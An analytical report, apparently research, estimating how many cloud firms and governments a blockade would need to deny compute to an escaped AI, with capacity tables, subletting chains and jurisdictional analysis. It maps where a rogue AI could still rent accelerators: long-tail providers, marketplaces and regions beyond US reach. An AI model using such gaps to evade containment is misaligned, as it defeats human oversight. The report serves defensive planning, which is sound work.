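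The short-term market is the easiest for an outsider to enter. It includes contracts of less than three months, on-demand rental (customers pay by the hour and can leave at any time) and spot rental (the provider can take the machine back at short notice). Customers can often sign up online without speaking to anyone. Many providers use this market to sell capacity left over from their contract customers, though some, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialise in it.

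On-demand prices are a poor guide to how much capacity is available, because providers usually keep them fixed for long periods while the number of free machines rises and falls. By March 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who had machines were holding on to them. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had nothing available. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers.

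Customers often reserve new capacity before it opens, so it does not necessarily help a newcomer. Crux AI, a joint venture between Google and the investment firm Blackstone, plans to bring its first 500 megawatts of TPUs into service in 2027. Meta's proposed contract would take three-quarters of that capacity, Infobae reports. Amazon's chief executive said in October that the company was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds, or some 6,000 a day, and that customers were taking up the capacity almost as fast, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026).

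### One chip, several landlords

Hyperscalers commonly sign a long contract with a neocloud and resell the capacity to an AI lab. The neocloud can then borrow on better terms, because the lender trusts a hyperscaler to pay, and the hyperscaler earns a share of the revenue without buying the chips. SemiAnalysis heard in early 2026 that some tenants were also subletting parts of their clusters.

A single chip may therefore have an owner, a hyperscaler that rents it from the owner, a tenant and a subtenant. To cut off the subtenant, a blockade needs only one of the other three to act. The owner could switch off the machine, the hyperscaler could close the tenant's account, or the tenant could end the sublet.

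This means a blockade can cover more chips than its members own. If Microsoft joined and CoreWeave did not, Microsoft could refuse customers access to the CoreWeave chips it rents. Those would be about 560,000 of CoreWeave's 781,000 H100e in 2025, leaving 220,000 outside the blockade, if Microsoft's share of the chips matched its likely 72% share of the revenue. The effect weakens as CoreWeave finds other customers. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue had fallen to 45% by the first quarter of 2026, with OpenAI providing another 20%.

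However, companies higher up the chain know less about the user. A neocloud that rents a whole building to Microsoft doesn't have a list of Microsoft's customers. If it had to act alone, it might have to break its contract and shut down machines that innocent customers were using. The tenant is better placed to remove only the offender, but a tenant that sublets a few spare servers may not be on any list of cloud providers, so the organisers of a blockade might not know to ask it.

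Google has also agreed to supply its TPUs through Oracle and Crux AI, according to IT Masters Mag, so it will no longer be the only company that decides who can rent one.

### What a newcomer could actually get

Removing the AI labs' 3.1 million H100e leaves about 5 million H100e. Hyperscalers and CoreWeave owned nearly all of the capacity the labs used. The table below assigns 500,000 H100e of it to CoreWeave and the rest to the hyperscalers. The long tail loses almost nothing, so its share rises from 12% of rentable capacity to 20% of what remains.

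Other customers' contracts tie up most of the remainder. If a typical contract lasts two years and end dates are spread evenly, about 4% of this capacity comes off contract each month. If customers renew half of those contracts, 2% becomes free. Long-tail providers probably have a larger share free because they do more short-term business, so the table uses 10% for them. No published figure directly supports the 2% or the 10%.

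| Tier | Rentable H100e, central case | Left after the AI labs | Free within a month | Obtainable H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 5.2 million | 2.6 million | 2% | 50,000 |
| Major neoclouds | 1.4 million | 0.9 million | 2% | 20,000 |
| Long tail | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 10% | 100,000 |
| Chinese clouds | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 2% | 10,000 |
| *Total* | *8.0 million* | *5.0 million* | – | *180,000* |

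The total would fall to about 40,000 H100e in a very tight market, with 0.5% free in most tiers and 2% in the long tail, and would rise to about 400,000 if those shares were 5% and 20%.

The long tail has an eighth of the rentable capacity in this estimate but more than half of what a newcomer could get. That result depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of the long tail's capacity is free. If only 2% were free, as in the other tiers, the long tail would supply 20,000 of about 100,000 obtainable H100e.

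The table leaves out subletting, which could return some of the labs' capacity to the market. If the labs sublet 1% of what they rent, a newcomer could rent from a pool about 30,000 H100e larger.

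## How many firms would have to take part?

Three firms could cover about half of the world's rentable accelerators, and about ten could cover 80%. If the research firm SemiAnalysis has judged the market correctly, 26 firms would cover 90% and 84 would cover 95%. Covering 99% would probably take several hundred.

| Coverage | Firms needed | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2–4 | Calculated from chip ownership |
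| 80% | about 10 | 5–45 | Calculated from chip ownership, with assumed sizes for the smaller firms |
| 90% | 26 | 14–180 | SemiAnalysis's claim; range calculated from chip ownership |
| 95% | 84 | 23–250 | SemiAnalysis's claim; range calculated from chip ownership |
| 99% | several hundred | 70–1,300 | Extrapolated |

None of these numbers is a direct measurement. SemiAnalysis's two come closest, but the company has not published the volumes behind them.

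The calculated figures assume that the largest firms join first. Microsoft has about 24% of rentable capacity, so if every other provider joined, the blockade would cover about 76%.

### The first ten firms

The estimates of rentable capacity at the end of 2025 give the top of the curve. In the central case, where the world total is 8 million H100e, the five largest providers add up as follows:

| Firm | Rentable H100e | Running total |
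|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.9 million | 24% |
| Amazon | 1.4 million | 41% |
| Google | 1.1 million | 55% |
| Oracle | 0.8 million | 65% |
| CoreWeave | 0.8 million | 75% |

If Microsoft and Amazon rent out 90% of their running chips, they reach 50% on their own. If they rent out only half, reaching 50% takes four firms.

After CoreWeave, each additional firm adds much less capacity. CoreWeave claims to be larger than the next 15 US and European neoclouds combined, and in the central case those 15 average 40,000 H100e each, or 0.5% of the market. Going from 75% to 80% of the market takes another 400,000 H100e, or ten neoclouds of that average size. The biggest Chinese clouds and the biggest of the 15 are well above that average, so about five of them might be enough.

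Other evidence from 2025 points to a steep drop after CoreWeave. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) described CoreWeave as the only company other than the hyperscalers with experience of reliably running clusters of more than 10,000 H100s.

CoreWeave's lead may since have narrowed. It took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*, while its rival Nebius took in $981 million, more than a quarter as much. In August, Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs NBIS vs IREN* put CoreWeave's active power capacity at about 1.5 gigawatts. Nebius was aiming for 0.8 to 1 gigawatt of connected power by the end of the year, and IREN, another neocloud, was planning 480 megawatts. Both Nebius and IREN have since reported delays. If they had met those targets, their combined capacity would have come close to CoreWeave's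 August figure. That total excludes 13 other neoclouds.

Revenue for the whole sector is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Synergy Research Group put neocloud revenue in 2025 at more than $25 billion, according to ServerNews' *Объём мирового рынка неооблаков достигнет $400 млрд к 2031 году*. CoreWeave earned $5.1 billion that year. If the next 15 companies together earned less than that, smaller companies must have earned about $15 billion or more, over half the total. More likely, the two sources measure different things. Synergy's figure is worldwide, and it includes Core Scientific, which rents data-centre space to CoreWeave.

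SpaceX has become one of the largest providers since these estimates were made. Its AI unit took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from renting out compute, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*. That is twice CoreWeave's revenue. A blockade organised today would need SpaceX to take part from the start.

### From 80% to 95%

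The 90% and 95% figures come from ClusterMAX, a rating system for which SemiAnalysis tests GPU clouds and interviews their customers. Patel and his co-authors estimated in March 2025 that the first round, which rated 26 providers, covered about 90% of the GPU rental market. In November, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) estimated that the second round, which rated 84 of the 209 providers SemiAnalysis was tracking, covered 95%.

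The second round therefore added 58 firms and about five percentage points:

5 points ÷ 58 firms = 0.09 points per firm

The 125 firms that SemiAnalysis tracked but did not rate hold at most the remaining 5%, an average of no more than 0.04% of the market each. In a market of 8 million H100e, that is at most 3,200 H100e per firm, compared with an average of about 7,000 for the 58 firms. Microsoft has about as much capacity as 275 firms with 7,000 H100e each.

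This arithmetic works only if the two percentages are points on the same curve, and they may not be. The market grew fast in the more than seven months between them, so the original 26 firms' share may no longer have been 90% by November. The March article also defines the first percentage in two ways, as a share of rental value in the subtitle and as a share of GPU volume in the text. According to the article, hyperscalers charge more per GPU than neoclouds do, so their share of value would be higher than their share of GPUs.

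Both rounds measure the market in GPUs, which presumably leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Including them would raise the coverage, because SemiAnalysis rated both companies. A bigger problem is that the market total includes firms SemiAnalysis doesn't know about, whose capacity it can only estimate. If that estimate is too low, both percentages are too high.

Fewer firms may also be enough, because SemiAnalysis was writing a guide for customers and did not choose providers by size alone. Its *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists 85 providers from the second round, one more than the article, and classes 26 of them as "unavailable" because they had not launched, had sold out or served only governments. Clouds that had not launched increase the number of firms without adding to the coverage.

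Chip ownership gives a rough check on SemiAnalysis's claims. Suppose five companies hold all the rentable capacity in China. Those five, the four hyperscalers that run public clouds, CoreWeave and the next 15 neoclouds would then hold 88% of all rentable capacity in the central case, close to SemiAnalysis's 90% for 26 firms. These 25 firms would hold 96% if the long tail is small and 78% if it is large.

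In the first table's central case, the long tail has about 1 million H100e, or about 5,500 for each of the roughly 180 other firms that SemiAnalysis tracked. If every long-tail provider were that size, 95% coverage would take about 130 firms in the central case and 250 in the case with the largest tail. Real providers differ in size, and recruiting the bigger ones first would lower both numbers. In the case with the smallest tail, 23 firms would be enough.

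SemiAnalysis published its third round of reviews in September 2026. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers and tracked 323, but its executive summary doesn't give the market share of the 77. If the 77 still held 95% of the market, the other 246 would share at most 5%.

### The last few percent

Raising the blockade's coverage from 95% to 99% would deny a rogue AI another 320,000 H100e, less than half of what Oracle's participation alone would. How many more firms this would take depends on how quickly provider size falls towards the bottom of the market, which nobody has measured.

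SemiAnalysis's two claims can be extrapolated in at least two ways. From the first claim to the second, the rated group grew by 58 firms and the share of capacity outside it halved, from 10% to 5%. One way is to assume that every further 58 firms would halve that share again, in which case covering 99% of capacity would take about 220 firms.

But the group also grew 3.2-fold. If each halving requires 3.2 times as many firms as the last, 99% takes about 1,300:

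84 × (84 ÷ 26)^(log₂ 5) ≈ 1,300

Here log₂ 5, or about 2.3, is the number of halvings between 5% and 1%. The second pattern fits the top of the market better. Extended back to the five largest firms, it gives them a share of just under 74%, close to the 75% estimated from chip ownership, while the first pattern gives them about 87%. This favours the estimate of 1,300 firms, but a pattern that holds for large clouds may not hold for firms with a few dozen servers.

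The longest public list of providers is in viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud* (2026), which counted 588 operators in July 2026, well short of 1,300. Viabandwidth is a commercial directory that sells sponsorship, and it doesn't estimate how many chips each company has. Still, its count shows that SemiAnalysis's list leaves out many small sellers. Of the 588 operators, 339 offer the H100 and 158 offer the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

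### Why the usual measures of concentration don't help

By the usual measures, GPU rental is fairly concentrated. One such measure is the combined share of the largest few firms, which is 75% for the top five. Another is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, where a monopoly scores 10,000, GPU rental scores about 1,265 in the central case. US competition authorities would call that moderately concentrated. The five largest firms account for all but about 11 of those points.

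Both measures are designed to show whether a few firms have enough of a market to raise prices. Squaring the shares makes large firms count for more and small ones for almost nothing. That is reasonable for judging power over prices, but a cloud with 0.05% of the market could host a rogue AI even though it can't set prices.

The index can change a lot while the number of firms needed for a blockade barely changes, and vice versa. If Microsoft and Amazon merged, the index would rise by about 830 points, but a blockade would need only one fewer firm. If every firm in the long tail split into ten, the index would fall by less than one point, but the number of firms needed for a 99% blockade would rise from about 185 to more than 1,600, assuming the firms in the tail are equal in size.

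The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71%, according to Epoch AI figures in The Daily Upside's *Neocloud Competition Heats Up As Nebius’ Market Value Rivals Coreweave’s*. Meanwhile, the number of providers that SemiAnalysis tracks has more than doubled since October 2024, so the organizers of a blockade would have to approach more firms.

### What counts as one firm

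Even the number of providers on a single list can be uncertain. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* (2025) reported 131 companies on the first ClusterMAX list, while SemiAnalysis later gave the number as 169. Counting providers is difficult partly because many sellers of GPU time own no GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* put brokers, platforms and aggregators in a separate category from the hyperscalers and two classes of neocloud.

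The viabandwidth directory tries to sort its 588 operators by where they get their capacity:

| Type of operator | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs its own infrastructure | 375 | 64% |
| Resells capacity from elsewhere | 76 | 13% |
| Marketplace | 32 | 5% |
| Not yet classified | 105 | 18% |

On these figures, between 375 and 480 of the operators run their own hardware. According to the directory, 157 of the 375 also run the network their machines are on. The directory lists the other 431 operators as using capacity located elsewhere, but this is an overstatement, because a company can own a rack of GPUs and still use the data centre's internet addresses.

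A reseller's participation in a blockade helps only to the extent that the reseller controls the chips. Microsoft rents machines from a neocloud for years at a time, and it can close a customer's account on them. A broker that books a server only when an order comes in can refuse the order, but the server's owner can still accept it directly or through another broker.

Marketplaces cause the opposite problem, because one name stands for many owners. SemiAnalysis lists Vast.ai, Akash Network and Salad Cloud as one provider each, but some hosts on these marketplaces are individuals with a single machine. Its 84 providers therefore represent more than 84 owners, perhaps thousands more. If Vast.ai joined a blockade, any host that then opened an account with a rival marketplace would reduce the coverage, even though no member had left.

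Sorting companies by type of business also leaves the question open. Viabandwidth's count by type includes 53 GPU marketplaces and 30 distributed networks, which pool GPUs from many locations. These 83 companies might depend on other people's machines, whereas its count by source of capacity includes 32 marketplaces.

Other providers appear under more than one name because companies rename themselves, sell under a brand or buy a competitor. SemiAnalysis's reviews pair Verda with DataCrunch, Hyperstack with NexGen, and Akamai with Linode. An organiser working from an old list might approach the same company twice. It would be worse to sign up one brand and assume the agreement also bound the others. The agreement would have to name the company that controls the machines and cover everything it sells, under any name.

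A list of providers may also overstate how many have to join, because a long-term tenant can cut off users just as the owner can. IREN has brought its first Horizon data centre online for Microsoft, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*, and Nebius is building up a site in New Jersey for the same customer. A list would show three firms, but Microsoft alone could cut off users at both sites.

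Nvidia, a chip company that most lists of cloud providers leave out, could become another intermediary. Under a $6.3 billion agreement, it can buy computing capacity that CoreWeave has not sold to anyone else. If Nvidia rented that capacity out, the blockade's organisers would need its cooperation too.

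## How many governments would have to take part?

The United States alone could probably bring about 85% of the world's rentable accelerators into a blockade, because most of the largest clouds are American companies. Reaching 95% would take about ten governments. These figures assume that governments act through the companies based in their countries. If each government could act only on chips inside its borders, reaching 95% would take about 14 governments.

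| Coverage | Governments needed, by location of the chips | By home country of the owner | By origin of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 (1–5) | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 (2–13) | 1 (1–3) | 1 |
| 95% | about 14 (12–25) | about 10 (2–18) | 1 (1–2) |

The brackets show how much each count changes under other data or assumptions. Every count assumes that the governments with the most capacity join first and that all providers obey. The last column has the lowest numbers, but export law gives a government little power over chips that are already running.

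### What each kind of authority allows

A government has the most control over accelerators inside its borders. It can order local staff to close an account and, if they refuse, seize the machines or cut off their electricity, whoever owns them. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), call this the most enforceable form of jurisdiction and note that every state has it. If the law already allows such an order and investigators know which building the machines are in, it could take effect within hours.

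States can also regulate their own companies abroad under the nationality principle. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that this gives a government a legal basis for regulating foreign data centres that its companies run. One order to Microsoft's head office could cover the company's data centres in every country. The company should be able to close the account quickly once it agrees, but a conflict with the host country's law could delay that for weeks or longer.

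The US government can use export law to block sales of American-designed chips or attach conditions to them, but not to switch off chips a buyer already has. According to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, the US export-control agency also doesn't treat renting out chips through a cloud as an export, though in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to change this. Export law would therefore work over months, by making providers worry about future supplies.

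These speeds are judgements, since the available studies count data centres and do not time government orders.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't show where the chips are, because a company may build data centres far from its headquarters. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large clouds (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and listed every cloud region. A region is a cluster of connected data centres that a customer can choose to use. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the Nvidia GPUs most useful for AI.

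China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22. Together with Singapore, which had five, they had more than half. The top 13 countries had at least 80%, and the top 25 had at least 95%.

These counts are probably much too high, because a region with a handful of old GPUs counts as much as one with tens of thousands of new ones. Only nine regions offered the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, and eight of those were in the United States. China's regions mostly offered the V100, which dates from 2017. The researchers interviewed ten specialists, including three from the large clouds, but none would say how many GPUs each region had. They generally agreed that American regions were likely to have more of any given type of GPU.

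In 2025 the same researchers repeated the exercise with nine cloud providers, adding the European firms Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), put the nine firms' share of the world cloud market at about 70%. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions the researchers found had AI accelerators, in 33 countries. The United States had 26 of these regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Keegan (2025), in *Just 32 countries have an AI data center*, counts 32 countries rather than 33 and reports that half of the regions with accelerators were in just five of them.

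Neither census included Oracle or CoreWeave, which together hold about a fifth of rentable capacity. The OECD now automates a similar count and plans to add both companies, according to its *AI compute*. Like the censuses, the OECD count records which chips a site offers but not how many.

Electrical capacity is a better guide to size. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identifies 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity worldwide in 2024, of which the United States had 9.2 gigawatts, or 67%. Some of this capacity was never for rent, such as Colossus, which xAI built in Tennessee for its own use. Excluding all of Tennessee's 1.1 gigawatts lowers the US share only to 64%, so the United States still passes 50% alone.

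For higher coverage, the best evidence is companies' announced plans for 2030. Under those plans, the United States would have 73% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and China and the United Kingdom would bring the total to 81%. The ten largest countries would have 93%. Those ranked fourth to tenth would average 1.7% each, so no country below them could have more than that. Reaching 95% would therefore take at least 12 countries. If the next countries have about 0.5% each, which is a guess, it would take 14.

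China's share is the least certain. It is 5% in the announced plans, but Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch AI data, puts the United States at 75% of frontier AI compute and China at 15%. On those figures, the two countries together would pass 80% without Britain.

### Where the owners are based

In the central estimate, 75% of rentable capacity belongs to the five largest providers, all American, and 6% to Chinese clouds. The remaining 19% belongs to smaller neoclouds and the long tail of other providers, and nobody has published a breakdown of their share by nationality.

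If American companies own half of it, the United States has authority over about 85% of rentable capacity, and China's participation raises that to a little over 90%. Companies from other countries hold the remaining 9.5%, and a blockade would have to cover about half of that to reach 95%. If this capacity is spread across countries in the same way as the GPU regions outside the United States and China in the 2023 census, eight more governments would have to take part, because eight countries had half of those regions. The total would then be ten governments.

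The number of governments needed depends heavily on how much of the remaining 19% small American providers own. If they own three-quarters of it, the United States and China reach 95% by themselves. If they own a quarter, reaching 95% takes 14 governments, or 18 if the long tail is also as large as in the high case.

American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions in a 2025 census, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The combined American and Chinese share of 95% seems to suggest that those two governments would be enough. But the census covered only nine large clouds and left out nearly all the small providers that a blockade would need for the last few percent of capacity.

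Richardson and colleagues searched more widely, looking for data-centre projects in 193 countries. They used an AI search tool to find candidates, then checked the sources by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, with $360 billion of recorded investment. Few projects disclosed their chips, so they used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

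American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share was 56%. The paper combines this with an estimate from Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's large data-centre capacity is inside the United States:

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

Using the AI figure instead of 48% gives 80%. Both results could be too low, because 36% of the investment had no identifiable operator. If American companies account for the same share of that 36% as of the rest, their share of foreign investment rises to 75%, and the total to almost 89%.

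Other features of the data push the estimate up. Information about Chinese data centres is scarce, and some of the projects may never open. The researchers also counted a few companies, including Equinix, as operators by default, subject to a manual check. Equinix mainly rents out space and power for other companies' servers. It could disconnect a customer's rack, but it usually couldn't close a single account on a cloud running on those servers.

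### Whose technology it is

The United States has far wider reach through technology. Nvidia supplied over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Huawei is the main exception, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) reports no evidence of significant sales of its AI chips outside China.

Of the 1.16 million H100e that Chinese customers held through official channels, about 400,000 came from Nvidia. That leaves at most about 760,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips, or less than 4% of the world total. If Chinese clouds rent out American and Chinese chips in the same proportions, Chinese technology makes up about 4% of rentable capacity and American technology 96%. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* gives a similar figure, over 95%, citing Oxford University. If Chinese clouds hold 9% of rentable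 capacity, the American share falls to about 94%, and China would also have to take part to reach 95% coverage.

The governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands could also each block or delay the supply of new AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines used to print them. Doing so would not stop a model from running on existing chips.

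### Is American authority abroad enough?

Supporters of acting through American companies point out that it would take few orders. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* made this argument in 2023, noting that most cloud providers were in the United States and subject to its rules. Richardson and colleagues rank authority over data-centre operators as potentially the second most far-reaching tool the United States has for influencing AI abroad, after export controls. The CLOUD Act of 2018 set a precedent by letting American investigators demand data from American companies wherever the data is stored.

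Lehdonvirta and colleagues are more doubtful. They warn that a state can struggle to enforce its laws on computers abroad and that other states may contest the attempt. Richardson and colleagues concede part of this, since they expect the United States would have to negotiate its claims with the host countries.

Suppose an escaped AI is running in a Frankfurt data center on a German company's cloud account with Microsoft, and the US government orders Microsoft to close the account. The German company could ask a German court to enforce its contract. If the US government also wanted the account's records, handing them over might break European data-protection law. And if Germany had required a local company to run the data center, Microsoft itself might have no way to close the account.

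Arrangements of this last kind may become more common. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a growing number of countries imposing controls on foreign clouds that go well beyond security and local data storage. In the EU, the Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of sovereignty with different requirements for European ownership, and it aims to keep non-European companies from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*

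The United States hosts about 67% of AI capacity, and American companies own about 85% of what can be rented. If American companies own all the chips inside the country, the 18-point difference is American capacity abroad. By this rough calculation, the dispute affects about 1.4 million of the 8 million H100e, more than Amazon's participation would add.

Host governments would probably not contest every account closure. Closing an account sends no personal data to another country, so it is less intrusive than a CLOUD Act demand, and most governments would also want an escaped AI off their own networks. The hard cases would arise when a host government doubts that the United States has identified the right account. US authority over American cloud providers is likely to be enough for a quick first response, but a blockade lasting months would need the agreement of the larger host countries.

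### China

Without China's participation, a blockade that works through companies could cover at most about 94% of rentable capacity. Chinese clouds hold about 500,000 H100e in the central estimate, though a newcomer could probably rent only about 10,000 of those within a month.

The United States has little authority over rentable GPU capacity in China, because Chinese companies own the chips and Huawei made many of them. Even American clouds give it little control there, because Amazon and Microsoft work through local partners.

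China's government also has authority over Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Chinese companies ran 39 AI regions in the 2025 census. If those included all 22 of the regions in China, the other 17 were in other countries. These may not amount to much capacity. Richardson and colleagues found that data centres run by Chinese companies made up only about 1% of data-centre investment outside China and the United States, though they think poor data makes their figures for Chinese companies too low. American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. The Chinese-run projects were mostly in Africa and South Asia, in countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. In the eight countries where only Chinese operators were identified, Washington would have no known American operator to turn to, so it would need help from Beijing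 or the host government.

Some Chinese firms also rent American chips abroad. Introl, which installs GPU hardware, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation into a data centre in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 2,304 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for about $100 million and rents them to the Shanghai start-up INF Tech.

### One cluster in Osaka

A larger deal in Japan shows how several governments can each control part of the same cluster. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had contracts worth more than $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips near Osaka. Introl's account of the report names the owner as Datasection, a Japanese company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure that year. The contracts run for three years, with options to extend. The reported numbers are plausible, since they work out at about $3 per chip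 per hour:

$1.2 billion ÷ (15,000 chips × 26,280 hours) = $3.04

The cluster amounts to about 37,500 H100e, or 0.5% of rentable capacity. That is about the average size of the 15 neoclouds below CoreWeave.

If an escaped AI got an account on these machines through Tencent, Japan could order Datasection to shut them down. But Datasection doesn't deal with the user directly, so it might have to cut off everyone on the cluster. China could order Tencent to close only the AI's account. The United States has no company of its own to give such an order to, but because an American company designed the chips, the United States could threaten to withhold future shipments. That might influence Datasection because it plans to install more than 100,000 Nvidia processors in Japan, Australia and possibly Europe.

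The Osaka cluster is in Japan and Japanese-owned, so the table counts all of it under Japan, not China. In practice, China may be the only government that could remove the AI without shutting out Tencent's other users. Datasection's next announced site, with 10,000 Nvidia B300 chips in Sydney, would give Australia's government some control over the company's machines too.

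## How are state-backed AI clouds spreading accelerators to more countries?

State-backed AI clouds probably held about 8% of the world's rentable accelerators at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's sales to them are growing faster than its sales to everyone else. If that continues, a blockade covering 95% of rentable capacity could need about 14 governments instead of ten, counting each cloud under its owner's home country. Both estimates are rough, because most of these clouds don't publish chip counts and the best evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells them the chips.

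### What "sovereign" means in practice

Governments and chip companies use the term "sovereign AI" for accelerator capacity built with a government's backing to serve its own country. The government may contribute land, electricity or money, but a company usually owns and runs the machines. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), which covers the three months to July 2026, that its sovereign business runs mainly through regional neoclouds. It said this is because a country will give land and power to a local cloud company on terms it would never offer a foreign hyperscaler.

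Public ownership is more common among research machines. Richardson and colleagues asked about "sovereign compute projects" in every country they searched, and found similar numbers of private, public and joint projects. Governments had a stake in nearly all the supercomputers, while most of the data centres were private and the compute clouds were most often public-private partnerships. Of the 775 projects, 537 involved a foreign government or company.

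The word "sovereign" covers several aims. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by four older meanings of sovereignty: control over what crosses a border, effective control inside it, freedom from outside authority, and recognition by other states. South Korea's programme is partly about freedom from outside authority. GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, which contradicted the South Korean government's position and encouraged efforts to build Korean models.

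Effective control matters most for a blockade, because a government that has it can get an account closed. But a government that wants to be free of outside authority could resist joining a blockade if the request came from Washington. A country may also have much less control than the label "sovereign" implies. Yew and colleagues compare today's sovereign AI contracts with the concessions that gave foreign companies control of Middle Eastern oil in the 20th century, and warn that buyers may remain dependent on the sellers.

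### How much Nvidia sells to them

Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK among the countries behind its state-backed sales, which made up about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. The list may be a poor guide to where the chips are. Nebius, for example, is based in the Netherlands, but its site for Microsoft is in New Jersey.

The share has probably risen since. Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that sovereign sales had grown by more than 80% in the year to the February–April quarter, slightly less than the 92% growth in all data-centre revenue. In the next quarter they rose by another 35%, to more than three times their level a year earlier. They more than tripled again in the quarter to October, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*. Nvidia reported total data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for that quarter,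 up 110%.

None of these announcements gave a dollar figure for sovereign sales. But if they made up 15% of data-centre revenue in the same quarter of 2025, and then exactly tripled, their share rose to about 21%:

15% × (3 ÷ 2.1) = 21%

That would be about $23 billion in three months. The starting share is the least certain input, because 15% is an average for the year and sovereign sales are uneven. The growth rates Nvidia gave for the first two quarters of its 2026 reporting suggest that sovereign sales fell by about a fifth between the corresponding quarters of 2025. A starting share of 12% would put the current share at 17%, and a starting share of 18% would put it at 26%.

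The upper end of that range looks too high. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion in the quarter, up 71%, and all other data-centre customers spent $47.5 billion, up 195%. If sovereign projects had accounted for 26% of the total, or $28 billion, American neoclouds and every business that buys its own machines would together have spent less than $20 billion.

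The $47.5 billion is a poor substitute for a figure on sovereign sales because it mixes too many kinds of customer, and Nvidia seems to have changed which customers it includes. In May, the company reported $37 billion from these customers for the February–April quarter. The growth rate it gave in August implies $32 billion for the same quarter, so Nvidia had apparently moved about $5 billion of sales to the hyperscale category.

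### From sales to rentable chips

Nvidia had sold 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, probably about 9 million of them that year, when its shipments almost tripled. State-backed projects accounted for 15% of its revenue, which would have bought about 1.3 million H100e at the slightly higher prices that smaller customers pay. If four-fifths of those chips were running at the end of the year, the same share as worldwide, the projects had about 1 million H100e in operation.

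Not all of that is for rent. Most state-backed projects are among the smaller owners, and the central estimate assumes that these owners rent out 60% of their running chips. On that assumption, state-backed projects had about 600,000 rentable H100e, or 8% of the world total (5% in the low case and 11% in the high case). These chips are already counted in the earlier estimates for the smaller neoclouds and the long tail, so they do not add to the 8 million.

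A newcomer could have rented only a fraction of these accelerators. If 2% were free within a month, as assumed for the major neoclouds, that would be 12,000 H100e. The 10% assumed for the long tail would raise that to 60,000, a third of everything a newcomer could rent anywhere.

### Who runs the new clouds

Nvidia has named many of its partners in these countries but hasn't said how many chips each one has. Few published rental terms exist, so the last column below is a judgement based on the type of organisation.

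| Place | Operator or project | Can outsiders rent? |
|---|---|---|
| India | Yotta and Neysa | Yes, renting out accelerators is their business |
| Malaysia | YTL AI Cloud | Yes |
| Taiwan | GMI Cloud | Yes |
| Australia | Firmus | Yes, though perhaps only large tenants |
| Armenia | Firebird | Yes, though perhaps only large tenants |
| Several African countries | Cassava Technologies | Yes |
| Japan | Noetra, which Nvidia calls the country's national AI company | Unclear; the planned site is for developing open models |
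| South Korea | LG and Hyundai Motor Group | Probably little, since both are industrial groups with uses of their own |
| Europe | 35 new supercomputers for science and industry | Mostly by application, for approved projects |

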